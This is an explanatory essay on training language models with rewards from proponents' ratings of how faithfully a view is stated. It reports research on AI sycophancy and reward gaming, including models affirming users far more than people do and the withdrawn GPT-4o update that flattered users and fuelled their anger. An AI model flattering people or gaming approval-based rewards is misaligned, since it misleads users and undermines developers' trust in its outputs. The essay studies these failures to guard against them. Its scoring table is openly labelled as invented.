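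Multiplying rewards could also help with the four texts about veganism, depending on how the developer scores the checklist. If C is 1 only for a text that covers the whole checklist, Textbook gets 0.10 and the others get nothing, so the model will learn to write complete texts and then to make them sound more like a vegan wrote them. But if the developer gives partial credit by multiplying R_check by R_detect, Prison gets the highest reward, 0.32.

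Detector rewards are still experimental. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability of training two models against each other but didn't eliminate it. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a model to give answers that a judge can't tell from a stronger model's. It uses subjects with checkable answers to test whether imitation improves ability, and reports evidence that it can.

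### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic already uses a somewhat similar reward. Its "character training" rewards Claude for responses that come closer to traits Anthropic has written in advance. Since early 2024, these have included traits about politics, such as trying to answer so that readers could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" and trying to explain different perspectives with nuance.

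The trait about being hard to identify concerns Claude's own voice, although it resembles a detection test. A model could pass as a conservative in a detection test and still sound like neither side when asked about the deficit. But a developer who rewarded this trait in every response would penalise the model for stating the conservative case convincingly, and would also reward replies that say almost nothing about politics.

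Anthropic describes this training as experimental and doesn't compare Claude with and without it. The even-handedness scores don't isolate the training's effect, because the Claude models in that test also had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed.

### How this differs from an answer key

Grading the same answer against an answer key gives the same result every time, but ratings from a small group of people vary. Suppose vegans would on average rate one text half a point above another, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8. If ten vegans rate each text, the worse text will get the higher average rating about 27% of the time. With forty vegans per text, this falls to about 11%, at four times the cost. Random errors like these mostly slow training down, since they favour different texts each time. Consistent errors do more harm because the model learns them,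 for example by writing longer texts if raters always prefer those.

The verdict also depends on who is asked, unlike the answer to a sum. Suppose vegans who care mainly about animals rate a text about suffering 6.5 and a text about health 5.0, while vegans who care mainly about health rate them 4.5 and 6.8. In a sample with 80% of the first group, the text about suffering wins by 6.1 to 5.4. If the developer recruits from a fitness forum and only 30% of the sample comes from the first group, the text about health wins by 6.3 to 5.1, even though both samples consist entirely of vegans.

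*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests a partial solution for Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate notes that add context to posts. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, instead of predicting one overall score. A developer could do the same with types of vegan and see which types object. She would still have to decide how much each type should count. An average also gives more influence to people who exaggerate their ratings, which is one reason the Habermas Machine uses rankings.

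Finally, a group can change its mind, and the reconstruction itself may cause the change. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds. In two thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. That is close to Dennett's "I wish I'd thought of putting it that way", but some of them had come to hold a view they didn't hold at the start. A developer can partly guard against this by getting ratings from proponents who haven't discussed the text. The developer also needs to collect new ratings from time to time, because a predictor trained on what a party's supporters believed in 2024 will keep rewarding that view after they have abandoned it.

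## Telling faithful reconstruction from flattery

A model that learns from vegans' ratings learns what vegans like to read about veganism. *Flattery* means winning proponents' approval by making their view look better than it is, at the cost of accuracy. A writer who reconstructs the libertarian case against redistribution could do it in at least four ways:

- praise the people who hold the view: "Libertarians, who have thought harder than most of us about freedom, …"
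- leave out an awkward commitment, such as that the state may not tax the rich to pay for a poor child's medicine
- supply better arguments than they have, perhaps from recent economics that few libertarians have read
- be so vague that anyone would agree: "People should be free to enjoy what is theirs."

Libertarians might rate any of these above a plain account of what they think. A rater who checks the text for false sentences may also find none, because the vague sentence is true of libertarians (and of nearly everybody else), and a text that omits a commitment can still be accurate in every line.

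### Thirty-nine copies of the same description

The classic evidence on vagueness is Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer, a psychologist in Los Angeles, gave the 39 students in his class a questionnaire about things like their hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and promised each a short description of their personality. A week later every student got a typed sheet with their own name on it, but the sheets were otherwise identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

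The students rated how well the description revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Thirty-four of them gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3 (Dickson and Kelly, 1985, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*). On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists have often repeated the demonstration, and lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario give an average of 4.2 for replications in the 1970s and 1980s. The result is now called the Forer effect or the Barnum effect.

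Forer had satisfied Rogers's rule with almost the whole class without using their answers. Thirty-eight students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 34 accepted that they were sociable at some times and reserved at others, which is true of most people. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. The two most popular statements were about self-criticism and self-doubt, so the experiment is better evidence that people accept vague descriptions of themselves than that they accept flattering ones.

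Two of Forer's conclusions apply directly to endorsement tests. The first is that people are easier to mislead when they judge a whole description than when they judge each statement in it. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5. The second is that a client's agreement proves little unless the description makes predictions that would be wrong for other clients.

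His students had reason to trust what they read, since it came from their teacher and apparently from a psychological test. Vegans who read an anonymous paragraph about veganism lack that reason and may be harder to please.

### Credit for trying

Proponents may also reward a writer for effort. Hwangpo, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *Social perspective-taking as a catalyst to building common ground between opposing parties*, asked American adults whether there should be a national mandate to teach climate change in schools. They showed each person a Facebook post by a fictional teacher who took the opposite side. One group read only the teacher's arguments. For a second group, the post began with three reasons someone on the reader's side might have, and called them valid or real. For a third, it began by saying the reader probably wanted what was best for children and the country.

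The researchers analysed answers from 558 people, who rated on a five-point scale how well the teacher had taken the reader's perspective. Opening with the reader's likely reasons raised the average rating by about one point, and opening with praise for the reader's intentions raised it by 0.4. Neither opening changed opinions detectably more than the teacher's arguments did alone.

But the teacher knew nothing about the readers. Everyone on the same side in the same condition read the same post, much as Forer's students all read the same sheet. The supplement, *Social Perspective-Taking as a Catalyst*, lists the four questions that made up the scale:

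1. How much effort did the teacher put into taking the perspective of people like you?
2. How motivated would the teacher be to understand how you feel?
3. How clearly did the teacher understand your point of view?
4. How accurately would the teacher describe how you see this issue?

The researchers averaged the answers, so a one-point rise could mean that readers thought the guess was accurate or that they appreciated the attempt. Silicon Canals quotes them acknowledging that the scale didn't separate the two, and that people might feel someone "is trying hard to take their perspective but doing so inaccurately".

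Reporting the fourth question separately would help, but that question only asks readers how accurate they think the teacher would be. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have had to collect each reader's reasons beforehand and compare them with the three in the post. The post also called those three reasons valid, so part of the effect may have come from readers being told they were right.

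Effort is a poor guide to accuracy. *Perspective mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when told to adopt their perspective. The conclusion, stated in the subtitle, is that accuracy requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective", meaning that it's better to ask people what they think than to try hard to imagine it.

### Why training would find all four

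A model doesn't have to intend to flatter anyone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers train a model on people's preferences (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In an idealised version of this training, every possible text becomes more or less common according to its reward:

new share = old share × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

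Here β is how hard the training pushes, and Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 100%.

Suppose that 10% of a model's accounts of libertarianism are flattering, and that libertarians rate each of these one point higher than a faithful one. The flattering share rises to 23% with β at 1, 45% with β at 2, and 69% with β at 3. Choosing among drafts has a similar effect. If the model writes 16 drafts and keeps the highest-rated one, it will keep a flattering one 81% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 is flattering.

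The reason a draft got the extra point doesn't affect this arithmetic. The draft may open with a compliment, leave out the child's medicine, or stay so general that nobody can object. If libertarians like the result, training makes that kind of draft more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait spreads this way when it correlates with high reward among the texts the model already writes. Training therefore can't reinforce vague accounts if the model never writes any.

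They also measured how often the reward is higher for the wrong answer. For each question in a set where a user had suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored these with publicly available reward models, which predict people's preferences. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed got the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

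### What sycophancy research adds

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The Decoder describes one of their cases, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins means you should take your rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

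In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Participants still rated the sycophantic AI higher in quality and trustworthiness, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues. A developer who used the participants' ratings as a reward would have reinforced the flattery.

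Agreement isn't always flattery, though. If a vegan says that cattle produce greenhouse gas, a model should agree. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse as a result. A statement of the vegan case written for vegans is supposed to meet the first two, so it is flattery only if it also meets the third.

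In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar distinction to three datasets of human preferences that developers use in training. For each pair of replies, they checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable one and whether agreement was appropriate. In one dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

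The raters and their instructions seem to matter a lot. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study the values of people in five countries, so raters there slightly preferred less agreement. This is a reason to ask proponents to catch errors in how their view is stated, rather than to choose the text they like best.

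Model judges can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The increase was larger, at seven points across 14 models, when a matching profile of the user came directly before the question. A developer who collects reconstructions should therefore leave any description of their raters out of the prompt.

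Models may learn some of their flattery before they are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. After the stage in which models learn from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

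This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' result. If preferences favour agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, the effects can cancel out overall. None of the three models was trained to win approval from people whose own view it was describing, so we can't tell from Yang and colleagues' result how such training would turn out.

Scores like these also depend on how researchers word and time their prompts. One of Yang and colleagues' three benchmarks is SycEval, in which a scripted user challenges the model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of the challenge together. The audit also cites evidence that models behave differently when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. The problem is worse where no answer key exists, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale*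 (2026) argues that researchers need a validated measure for such cases.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

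OpenAI's tests hadn't caught this. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it gave the results more weight. It later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

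Several things changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. But users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, and a second measure of approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to seek approval.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as ChatGPT users do, because people prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. If they are right, an endorsement test is an especially risky source of reward, because the raters are judging descriptions of themselves.

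### Adjusting the ratings

The obvious remedy is to detect flattery and subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In the example above, where flattering accounts earn one point too many, a penalty of one point keeps their share at 10%. Such a detector is hard to build. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often convey a stance through what they choose to mention, so any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. The other remedies involve checking for more specific symptoms.

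The developer can stop rewarding scores above the genuine baseline:

R_cap(y) = min(R_endorse(y), 0)

Of the four texts about veganism, Kindness scored 0.6 above the baseline and Textbook 0.1 above it. With the cap, both get zero, so training no longer rewards Kindness more than Textbook, but another criterion is needed to choose between them. A score well above the baseline is still a useful warning, as it was when judges found GPT-4.5 more human than real people. But a faithful account that includes awkward commitments may score below the baseline, and so lose to flattery that reaches it. Real proponents also flatter themselves, which raises the baseline.

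Vagueness is easier to catch, because outsiders agree with vague texts as well. The developer can subtract their ratings:

R_gap(y) = proponents' average rating − outsiders' average rating

In the British study, vegans rated arguments for veganism 6.0 on average and non-vegans rated them 4.55, a gap of 1.45. Vegans rated kindness 6.6, but non-vegans might easily rate it 6.3, which would leave a gap of 0.3. The gap for Forer's description would have been about zero, since another class would probably have accepted it just as readily.

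A model can score well under this remedy by annoying outsiders. Vegans gave Prison, the text in favour of jailing people for eating cheese, an average of 3.1. If non-vegans gave it 1.2, its gap would be 1.9, larger than the gap for real arguments. The subtraction also penalises a writer for stating premises that both sides share, even when the view depends on them. Capping the gap at the level genuine statements reach would reduce the incentive to annoy people, but it wouldn't help with shared premises.

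### Asking proponents something else

Proponents can write down their commitments before they see any reconstruction. The developer then counts how many of those commitments the text includes, and how many of the text's claims the proponents did not record. If vegans recorded eight main commitments and a text includes six of them plus three other claims, it covers 75% of their recorded commitments, and a third of its claims are extra. These counts expose both missing commitments and borrowed arguments. Recording the commitments first also prevents a good text from changing what proponents report, as seems to have happened to some participants in the Habermas Machine experiments.

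But people don't record everything they believe. They leave out what they take for granted, so a correct claim about their view can look invented. They may also describe themselves too kindly, and then a flattering reconstruction will match the record.

A test on new cases relies less on how people describe themselves. After writing its reconstruction, the model predicts how proponents will answer questions that the text doesn't discuss. For example, they might be asked whether a lazy person may keep $1,000 that a fan gave him as a friend, though he did nothing to earn it. Most libertarians would presumably say yes, but someone who relied on the desert version of Nozick's argument would predict no. If 90% of libertarians say yes, a prediction of 85% has a squared error of 0.0025, while a prediction of 30% has a squared error of 0.36. Vague reconstructions do badly because they imply nothing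 definite about such a case.

The model might predict correctly from its general knowledge of libertarians even if its text is vague, so a separate reader, human or model, should make the predictions from the text alone. Correct predictions can also come from wrong reasons. Forer cites a study in which judges of case histories made the same prediction on different grounds, and a hard-working Chamberlain may keep his money under both the entitlement and the desert versions. The test therefore has to use cases where the rival accounts lead to different predictions.

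The developer can also show proponents two texts that differ in only one commitment. Both might say Chamberlain should keep the money, one "because he earned it" and the other "because the fans were entitled to give it to him". Any praise, warmth or good prose is the same in both, so proponents can choose only on the basis of the reason. A safety net someone has quietly added to Nozick's view is much easier to notice when the other text lacks it. But proponents can still choose the commitment they wish their view had. The method also catches only the errors somebody thought to test for, and each one needs a separate pair of texts.

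### Checking the text against sources and critics

When the view belongs to a particular author, a reader can check each claim against the author's work. This catches the iron man version of Nozick, because the guaranteed minimum isn't in his work. It may miss the weak man version, which relies on something Nozick did write, so the reader also has to check whether the text presents an aside as his main reason. The check is harder to apply to a group, because most groups have no single book that sets out their view, and a model that can choose its own sources will find some that support its version.

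Awkward commitments are easier to find with help from people who dislike the view. The developer asks critics what the view commits its holders to, asks proponents which of these commitments they admit, and requires the text to include those. Critics of Nozick's theory would soon mention that it forbids the state to force some citizens to help others. Nozick admitted this in his preface, calling it a noteworthy implication.

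The critics' wording needs care, because proponents will deny that "libertarians want poor children to die" but may admit a fairer version. A model can meet the requirement while burying the commitment in a subordinate clause or explaining it away. Straw men may also pass this test, because an exaggerated account usually includes whatever critics complain about.

### The five versions of Nozick, scored

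The table applies these remedies to the five versions of the Chamberlain argument. **All the numbers are invented.** The imagined raters are fairly moderate libertarians, most of whom haven't read Nozick, and they judge only the argument that each version attributes to Nozick. The genuine baseline is 5.5. All scores run from 0 to 1 except those in the first row.

| Measure | Straw man | Weak man | Faithful | Iron man | Desert |
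|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians' rating, out of 7 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| A. Rating capped at the baseline | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B. Rating minus outsiders' rating | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| C. Match with commitments recorded beforehand | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| D. Share of new cases a reader predicts correctly | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
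| E. Share who choose it over near-identical versions | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| F. Agreement with Nozick's book | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| G. Share of admitted commitments it states | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A × B × C × E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 | **0.19** |
| A × D × F | 0.01 | 0.19 | **0.84** | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Row A is the rating minus 1, divided by 4.5 (the baseline minus 1) and capped at 1. For row B, outsiders rated the five versions 1.4, 2.6, 2.9, 5.5 and 4.0, and the differences are divided by 6, the largest possible. Row G uses two commitments that critics of the Chamberlain argument might cite: that a very unequal distribution can be just, and that the state may not take the money back to restore the earlier distribution.

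The faithful version comes third on ratings alone. Subtracting outsiders' ratings removes the iron man, which outsiders like almost as much as libertarians do. But no remedy that depends on what libertarians say about the text or their own reasons removes the desert version. Libertarians like it, listed something similar beforehand, and choose it over its near twin. Multiplying all four scores still puts it first.

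Combining the capped rating with the new cases and the book gives the faithful version a clear lead. The book rules out the desert version as an account of Nozick. The new cases also count against it, because in this example even libertarians who say that Chamberlain earned his money would let the lazy friend keep his. The weak man does well against the book, but the capped rating lowers its score. Multiplying by row G as well would reduce the weak man's score to zero and leave the faithful version's at 0.84.

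For a group with no book, the faithful version still scores highest using the capped rating and the new cases, at 0.84, ahead of the iron man at 0.60. This result depends on the assumption about the friend. If most libertarians said that he must give the money back, the desert version would predict their answers better and would be the more faithful account of their view.

### When proponents reject an accurate account

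Suppose that Anna, a libertarian, agrees that people may keep whatever they have justly acquired, and that the state may not take it from them to help somebody else. A writer concludes that, on Anna's view, the state may not tax a billionaire to save a sick child whose parents can't pay and whom no charity will help. The conclusion follows from what she agreed to, but when Anna reads it, she sincerely says that it isn't what she thinks.

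One answer is that the writer has misdescribed Anna by presenting an objection to her view as part of it. Her view consists of what she accepts, and she doesn't accept the conclusion. She can't consistently keep both principles and reject the conclusion, but that doesn't determine which principle she would give up. She may decide that her second principle has exceptions, and perhaps she always applied it that way without saying so. Nozick himself, in a footnote, declined to settle whether rights are absolute or may give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

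The other answer is that the writer is right and Anna is mistaken about her own view. Lewiński and Oswald's standard for interpretation allows this, since people are responsible for what follows from what they say, even if they haven't said it themselves. If a sincere denial were enough to prove the writer wrong, nobody could show that a view has consequences its holders sincerely deny. Forer objected to personal validation because it presupposes that people can judge themselves objectively. He was worried about people accepting false descriptions of themselves, but the same lack of objectivity can make them reject true ones.

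Either answer would cause problems as a training rule. If Anna's rejection always counts against the model, it will learn to leave out implications that proponents dislike, which is one of the four kinds of flattery. If her rejection never counts, the model can attribute to her whatever it can derive, perhaps using a premise she doesn't hold, and treat her objection as confusion.

It helps to ask Anna about the premises and the case separately, before showing her the conclusion. If she says the state may tax the billionaire, her principle had an exception that the writer missed, and the account was wrong. If she says it may not, she did hold the implication and disliked seeing it in print. If she has never thought about such a case, she has no settled view of it, and a faithful account shouldn't attribute one to her.

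Anna may also accept both principles without exceptions, accept each step of the argument, and still reject the conclusion. The text can then report that she holds the principles, that critics argue they rule out taxing the billionaire, and that she denies this. Libertarians can judge the first and third claims. The validity of the critics' argument doesn't depend on what libertarians believe, so people on either side who can follow the argument should check it.

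## What a pass shows about understanding and about truth

Suppose a socialist states the libertarian case against redistribution, libertarians accept her account, and the checks for flattery find nothing wrong with it, but she still rejects libertarianism. In his original post on Econlib, Caplan argued that cases like hers are evidence about the view itself. He wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can explain it correctly and still disagree with it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreeing with it, as in his example of free trade. He allowed that the criterion isn't perfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

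### Does an informed rejection count against a view?

People who know an argument well should be better at noticing its flaws, so they should reject bad arguments more often than good ones. How much a single rejection proves depends on the size of that difference:

new odds that the view is false = old odds × (share who reject a false view ÷ share who reject a true view)

Suppose that among people who can state a view correctly, 70% reject it if it is false and 50% reject it if it is true. If libertarianism had a 50% chance of being false beforehand, rejection by a socialist who can state it raises that chance to 58%. But libertarians can state their view too, and one libertarian's acceptance lowers the chance from 50% to 38%. So we would have to count everyone who can state the view, whether they accept or reject it.

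Even that count can mislead, because people choose what to study. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 belong to a small church. Eighty members can explain its doctrine, but only 45 of the other 900 people can, since few outsiders have reason to learn it. Of the 125 people who can explain the doctrine, 64% believe it. These figures would be the same if the doctrine were false, even though understanding seems to lead to belief. Free trade may be a similar case. Economists can explain the argument for it and mostly accept it, perhaps because the argument is good, but people who found it unconvincing may have been less likely to become economists.

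Caplan also said that being able to pass is a sign of objectivity and wisdom. This fits badly with his argument about what economists are taught. If he is right, a libertarian economist may pass only because Princeton required him to learn the other side's views. A pass by Krugman would be better evidence of an open mind, since no one required him to read libertarians such as Nozick.

Some views are also easier to imitate than others. A reader of the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, pointed out that a UFO enthusiast could pass as a sceptic by saying that there has never been any good evidence, while a sceptic would have to learn a lot of arbitrary explanations to pass as an enthusiast. The enthusiast would probably win without being more objective.

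David Friedman, commenting on Caplan's post, drew the more modest conclusion that if you can't argue the other side about as well as its supporters, you shouldn't be too confident that you are right. Another commenter objected that he can reject a proof that one equals five without finding the step that divides by zero, and he thought he could dismiss communism in the same way. A third replied that he had once dismissed conservatism and libertarianism that way, and changed his mind only after he stopped doing so. The second commenter is right about the proof, but very few political conclusions are as certain as the fact that one doesn't equal five.

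### Passing from memory

In 2014 Smith argued that a person who passes an ideological Turing test might not understand the view. He compared the test to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Smith thought that an ideology has a limited set of questions and answers, so an outsider could memorise them.

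Smith's example was the Austrian school of economics, whose followers hold that economics can start from the axiom that humans act. He copied a defence of the axiom from the Mises Institute's website. The defence was that denying the axiom is itself an action, so anyone who denies it contradicts himself. Smith said he had no idea what this meant, but he thought that if he changed the wording a little, a judge from that school might well prefer him to a real believer who had studied the website less carefully.

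He also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a deliberately nonsensical article published in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*. Two of Smith's readers replied that the editors later said they had wanted the article because a physicist wrote it, and wouldn't have taken it from someone in the humanities. If that is true, Sokal passed as a friendly outsider rather than as a member of the group. (One of the two admitted that he was quoting the editors from memory.)

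A better reply was that Smith's complaint applies to nearly every exam. Students can recite answers they don't understand, so mathematics professors change the question enough that a memorised answer won't fit. Changing the questions also answers Smith's claim that they are limited. An ideology may have only a few dozen slogans, but nobody can list in advance every case its followers might apply them to.

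Smith also asked whether we should believe someone who passes and then says he never understood a word. One reader thought that reciting an ideology well enough is understanding it, and that if the ideology is all nonsense, the impostor understands it as well as anybody. But what counts as "well enough" depends on the questions. The impostor's claim not to understand is believable if he answered only the usual ones. If he also handled a long series of new cases as Austrians would, he probably understood more than he admits, even if he thinks the whole theory is silly.

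### What would count as grasp

Another of Smith's readers had argued with Austrians about their axiom that humans act. He compared it to a joke in which Mario asks Luigi whether he is awake and Luigi says no. Mario says Luigi must be awake to answer, and concludes that Luigi never sleeps. Similarly, someone who denies that humans act is acting at that moment, but it doesn't follow that he acts at any other time. He said Austrians answered that Mises was only talking about purposeful behaviour. He thought this made the elaborate argument unnecessary, because the axiom then means only that purposeful action is purposeful.

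A judge could use this exchange to find out whether an outsider grasps the Austrian view:

- **A new case.** Does a sneeze count as action? A person who knows what the axiom is about will say no, because nobody sneezes for a purpose. The defence that Smith copied doesn't mention sneezing.
- **A follow-up question.** What would an Austrian say to Mario? The outsider has to produce the point about purpose, which is a reply to an objection rather than part of the standard defence.
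- **The disputed premise.** Where exactly does the outsider disagree? He might accept that people act purposefully but deny that this tells us anything about prices or wages. Austrians can then say whether that is the step they would have to defend.

The third task is the hardest to fake, and proponents can check it without conceding anything. Suppose one critic rejects the Wilt Chamberlain argument because she thinks Chamberlain doesn't deserve his money. A follower of Nozick can reply that the argument would hold even if she were right. A second critic accepts every step except the claim that people with just shares may transfer them without limit. Nozick's follower will think she is wrong, but should agree that the argument would fail if she were right. The second critic has understood what the argument depends on. Repeating the task with several arguments would make a lucky guess less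 likely.

None of these tasks requires acting talent. One reader of Caplan's follow-up post on Econlib (2011) complained that the idea was suffering from "mission creep". He said its original purpose was to see whether people could articulate their opponents' beliefs, not whether they could convincingly pretend to hold those beliefs or share their opponents' feelings. A commenter on Noahpinion noticed something similar in the yearly contests between Catholics and atheists run by the blogger Leah Libresco. Weaker contestants gave themselves away by not knowing the facts, while well-informed impostors differed from the real believers and atheists only marginally, in emotion, emphasis and style. That is one person's impression, but if it is right, making such a test harder without changing the questions mostly rewards better acting.

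### Understanding people who are wrong

Caplan values understanding opponents partly as a way to find out who is right, but the philosopher Michael Hannon values it even when it doesn't help with that. Defenders of deliberative democracy, the theory that public reasoning should be central to democracy, often say that debate leads citizens towards the truth. In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, Hannon (2020) doubts this because political discussion often polarises people. He argues that debate has another benefit, which he calls empathetic understanding.

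Hannon starts from the account that you understand someone by imagining that you have their beliefs and desires while setting your own aside. If you know that I want bread and believe Waitrose is the best place nearby to get it, you can see why I am walking there, even if you know the shop is shut. In the same way, Hannon says, we can come to see why a policy looks sensible to its supporters even when it isn't.

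Hannon recommends the ideological Turing test, which he calls the political Turing test, as a useful but imperfect check for understanding. It tests only part of what he thinks understanding requires. He says that to understand why a man voted for Donald Trump, we have to recognise the man's goal as good from the man's point of view. An outsider might list the man's reasons accurately and apply them to new cases, yet still be baffled that anyone cares about them.

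A person who accepts a reconstruction of his view may not know his own motives. Hannon takes this objection from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who points out that people often rationalise. For example, someone might sincerely say that he opposes a new railway because of its cost, when he is really worried about noise at night. He will accept a reconstruction that mentions only the cost. It states his case faithfully, but a psychologist would also need to know about his worry to predict how he would react to a cheaper, equally noisy railway.

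Two of Hannon's other points count against Caplan's inference. He quotes Olivia Bailey's warning that when we can't imagine having someone's attitude, we naturally suspect that it makes no sense. But we may fail to imagine it for reasons unrelated to the attitude, such as how different the person is from us. So failing to understand a view is not evidence against it.

Hannon also imagines a woman named Sheela, whose elitist parents taught her that rule by the knowledgeable is better than democracy. Suppose her parents were right. If Sheela learns to see the democrats' point of view, she may become less dogmatic but also less accurate. Hannon thinks we might still want her to do it, because she had believed the truth lazily. This is a real benefit, but Sheela would score higher on a measure of open-mindedness even as her beliefs became less accurate.

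The political theorist Mary Scudder argues that citizens in a democracy owe each other a fair hearing, which requires listening rather than empathy. Sodoma and Sharp, who discuss her argument in *Beyond Dichotomies*, defend a role for empathy but accept that listening without it is sometimes better.

### When nobody is clearly qualified to judge

Everything so far has relied on proponents who exist, agree with each other, know their own view and answer honestly, but many views don't have such proponents.

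**A view may have no living holders.** Scholars can compare an account of a dead author's view with the author's books, but some groups left very few. Until a large find of manuscripts in Egypt in 1945, historians knew the early Christian groups called Gnostics mainly through writers who attacked them. Anyone who reconstructed Gnosticism from those attacks risked repeating a straw man, and no Gnostics were left to object. The find allowed a kind of test by letting historians compare what they had expected with what the Gnostics wrote. A researcher can imitate this with a prolific author by giving the outsider some of the author's works and asking what the author wrote about a particular case in the others. This won't work well with a language model trained on all of them.

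A movement may be divided. A commenter on Econlib (2013) suspected that conservatives and progressives are each an alliance of people with very different priorities who defend one another for political reasons. Suppose a movement has two equal factions. A precise account of one faction's view is accepted by 90% of that faction and 10% of the other, an average of 50%. A vague account that blurs the difference is accepted by 60% of each. The vague account scores higher on average, though neither faction likes it much. It is better to score each account against the faction it describes, and to require anyone describing the whole movement to say where the factions disagree.

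The researcher must still decide who belongs to the movement. One of Smith's readers noted that the real members alongside the impostor in Caplan's chat room would first have to pass an ideological Turing test themselves, and asked how anyone could select them. The same problem arises for the judges. In practice, researchers can avoid needing another test by asking people where they stand, as Brand and colleagues did, or by recruiting members of an organisation. Either choice partly determines the result, so researchers should report it with the score.

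People who hold a view may misread its founding text. Some Christians would probably accept "money is the root of all evil" as what the Bible teaches, but the verse, in the First Letter to Timothy, is about the *love* of money. A reconstruction that condemns money itself may therefore state those Christians' belief faithfully while misstating the verse. They can judge whether it matches what they believe, and readers of Greek can check it against the text. If the believers also say that they believe whatever the verse says, a faithful account has to report both their commitment to the text and their mistake about it.

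**People who hold a view may not want outsiders to understand it.** A group with an ugly doctrine may describe it more mildly in public, and its members will then reject an accurate account. Ron Stallworth learned what Klansmen told each other only because they thought he was one of them. A researcher who isn't undercover can compare members' answers with their private documents and with what they do.

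Others want outsiders to understand but gain something by denying that anyone has. In a discussion of libertarians who feel that nobody appreciates their depth, one of Smith's readers remarked that people who feel this way can dismiss anyone who disagrees as not understanding them. Smith thought that people who bring up the ideological Turing test in an argument usually just want their opponent to adopt their terms and premises. Hiding the authors' names helps reveal such motives. If proponents accept a statement when they think an ally wrote it but reject it when they learn that an outsider did, they aren't objecting to its content.

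### Arguing the other side changes people's minds

The work of stating a view may change a person's judgment of it. Caplan's inference assumes that she is fairly neutral, since it counts her judgment as evidence once she has learned and considered the view.

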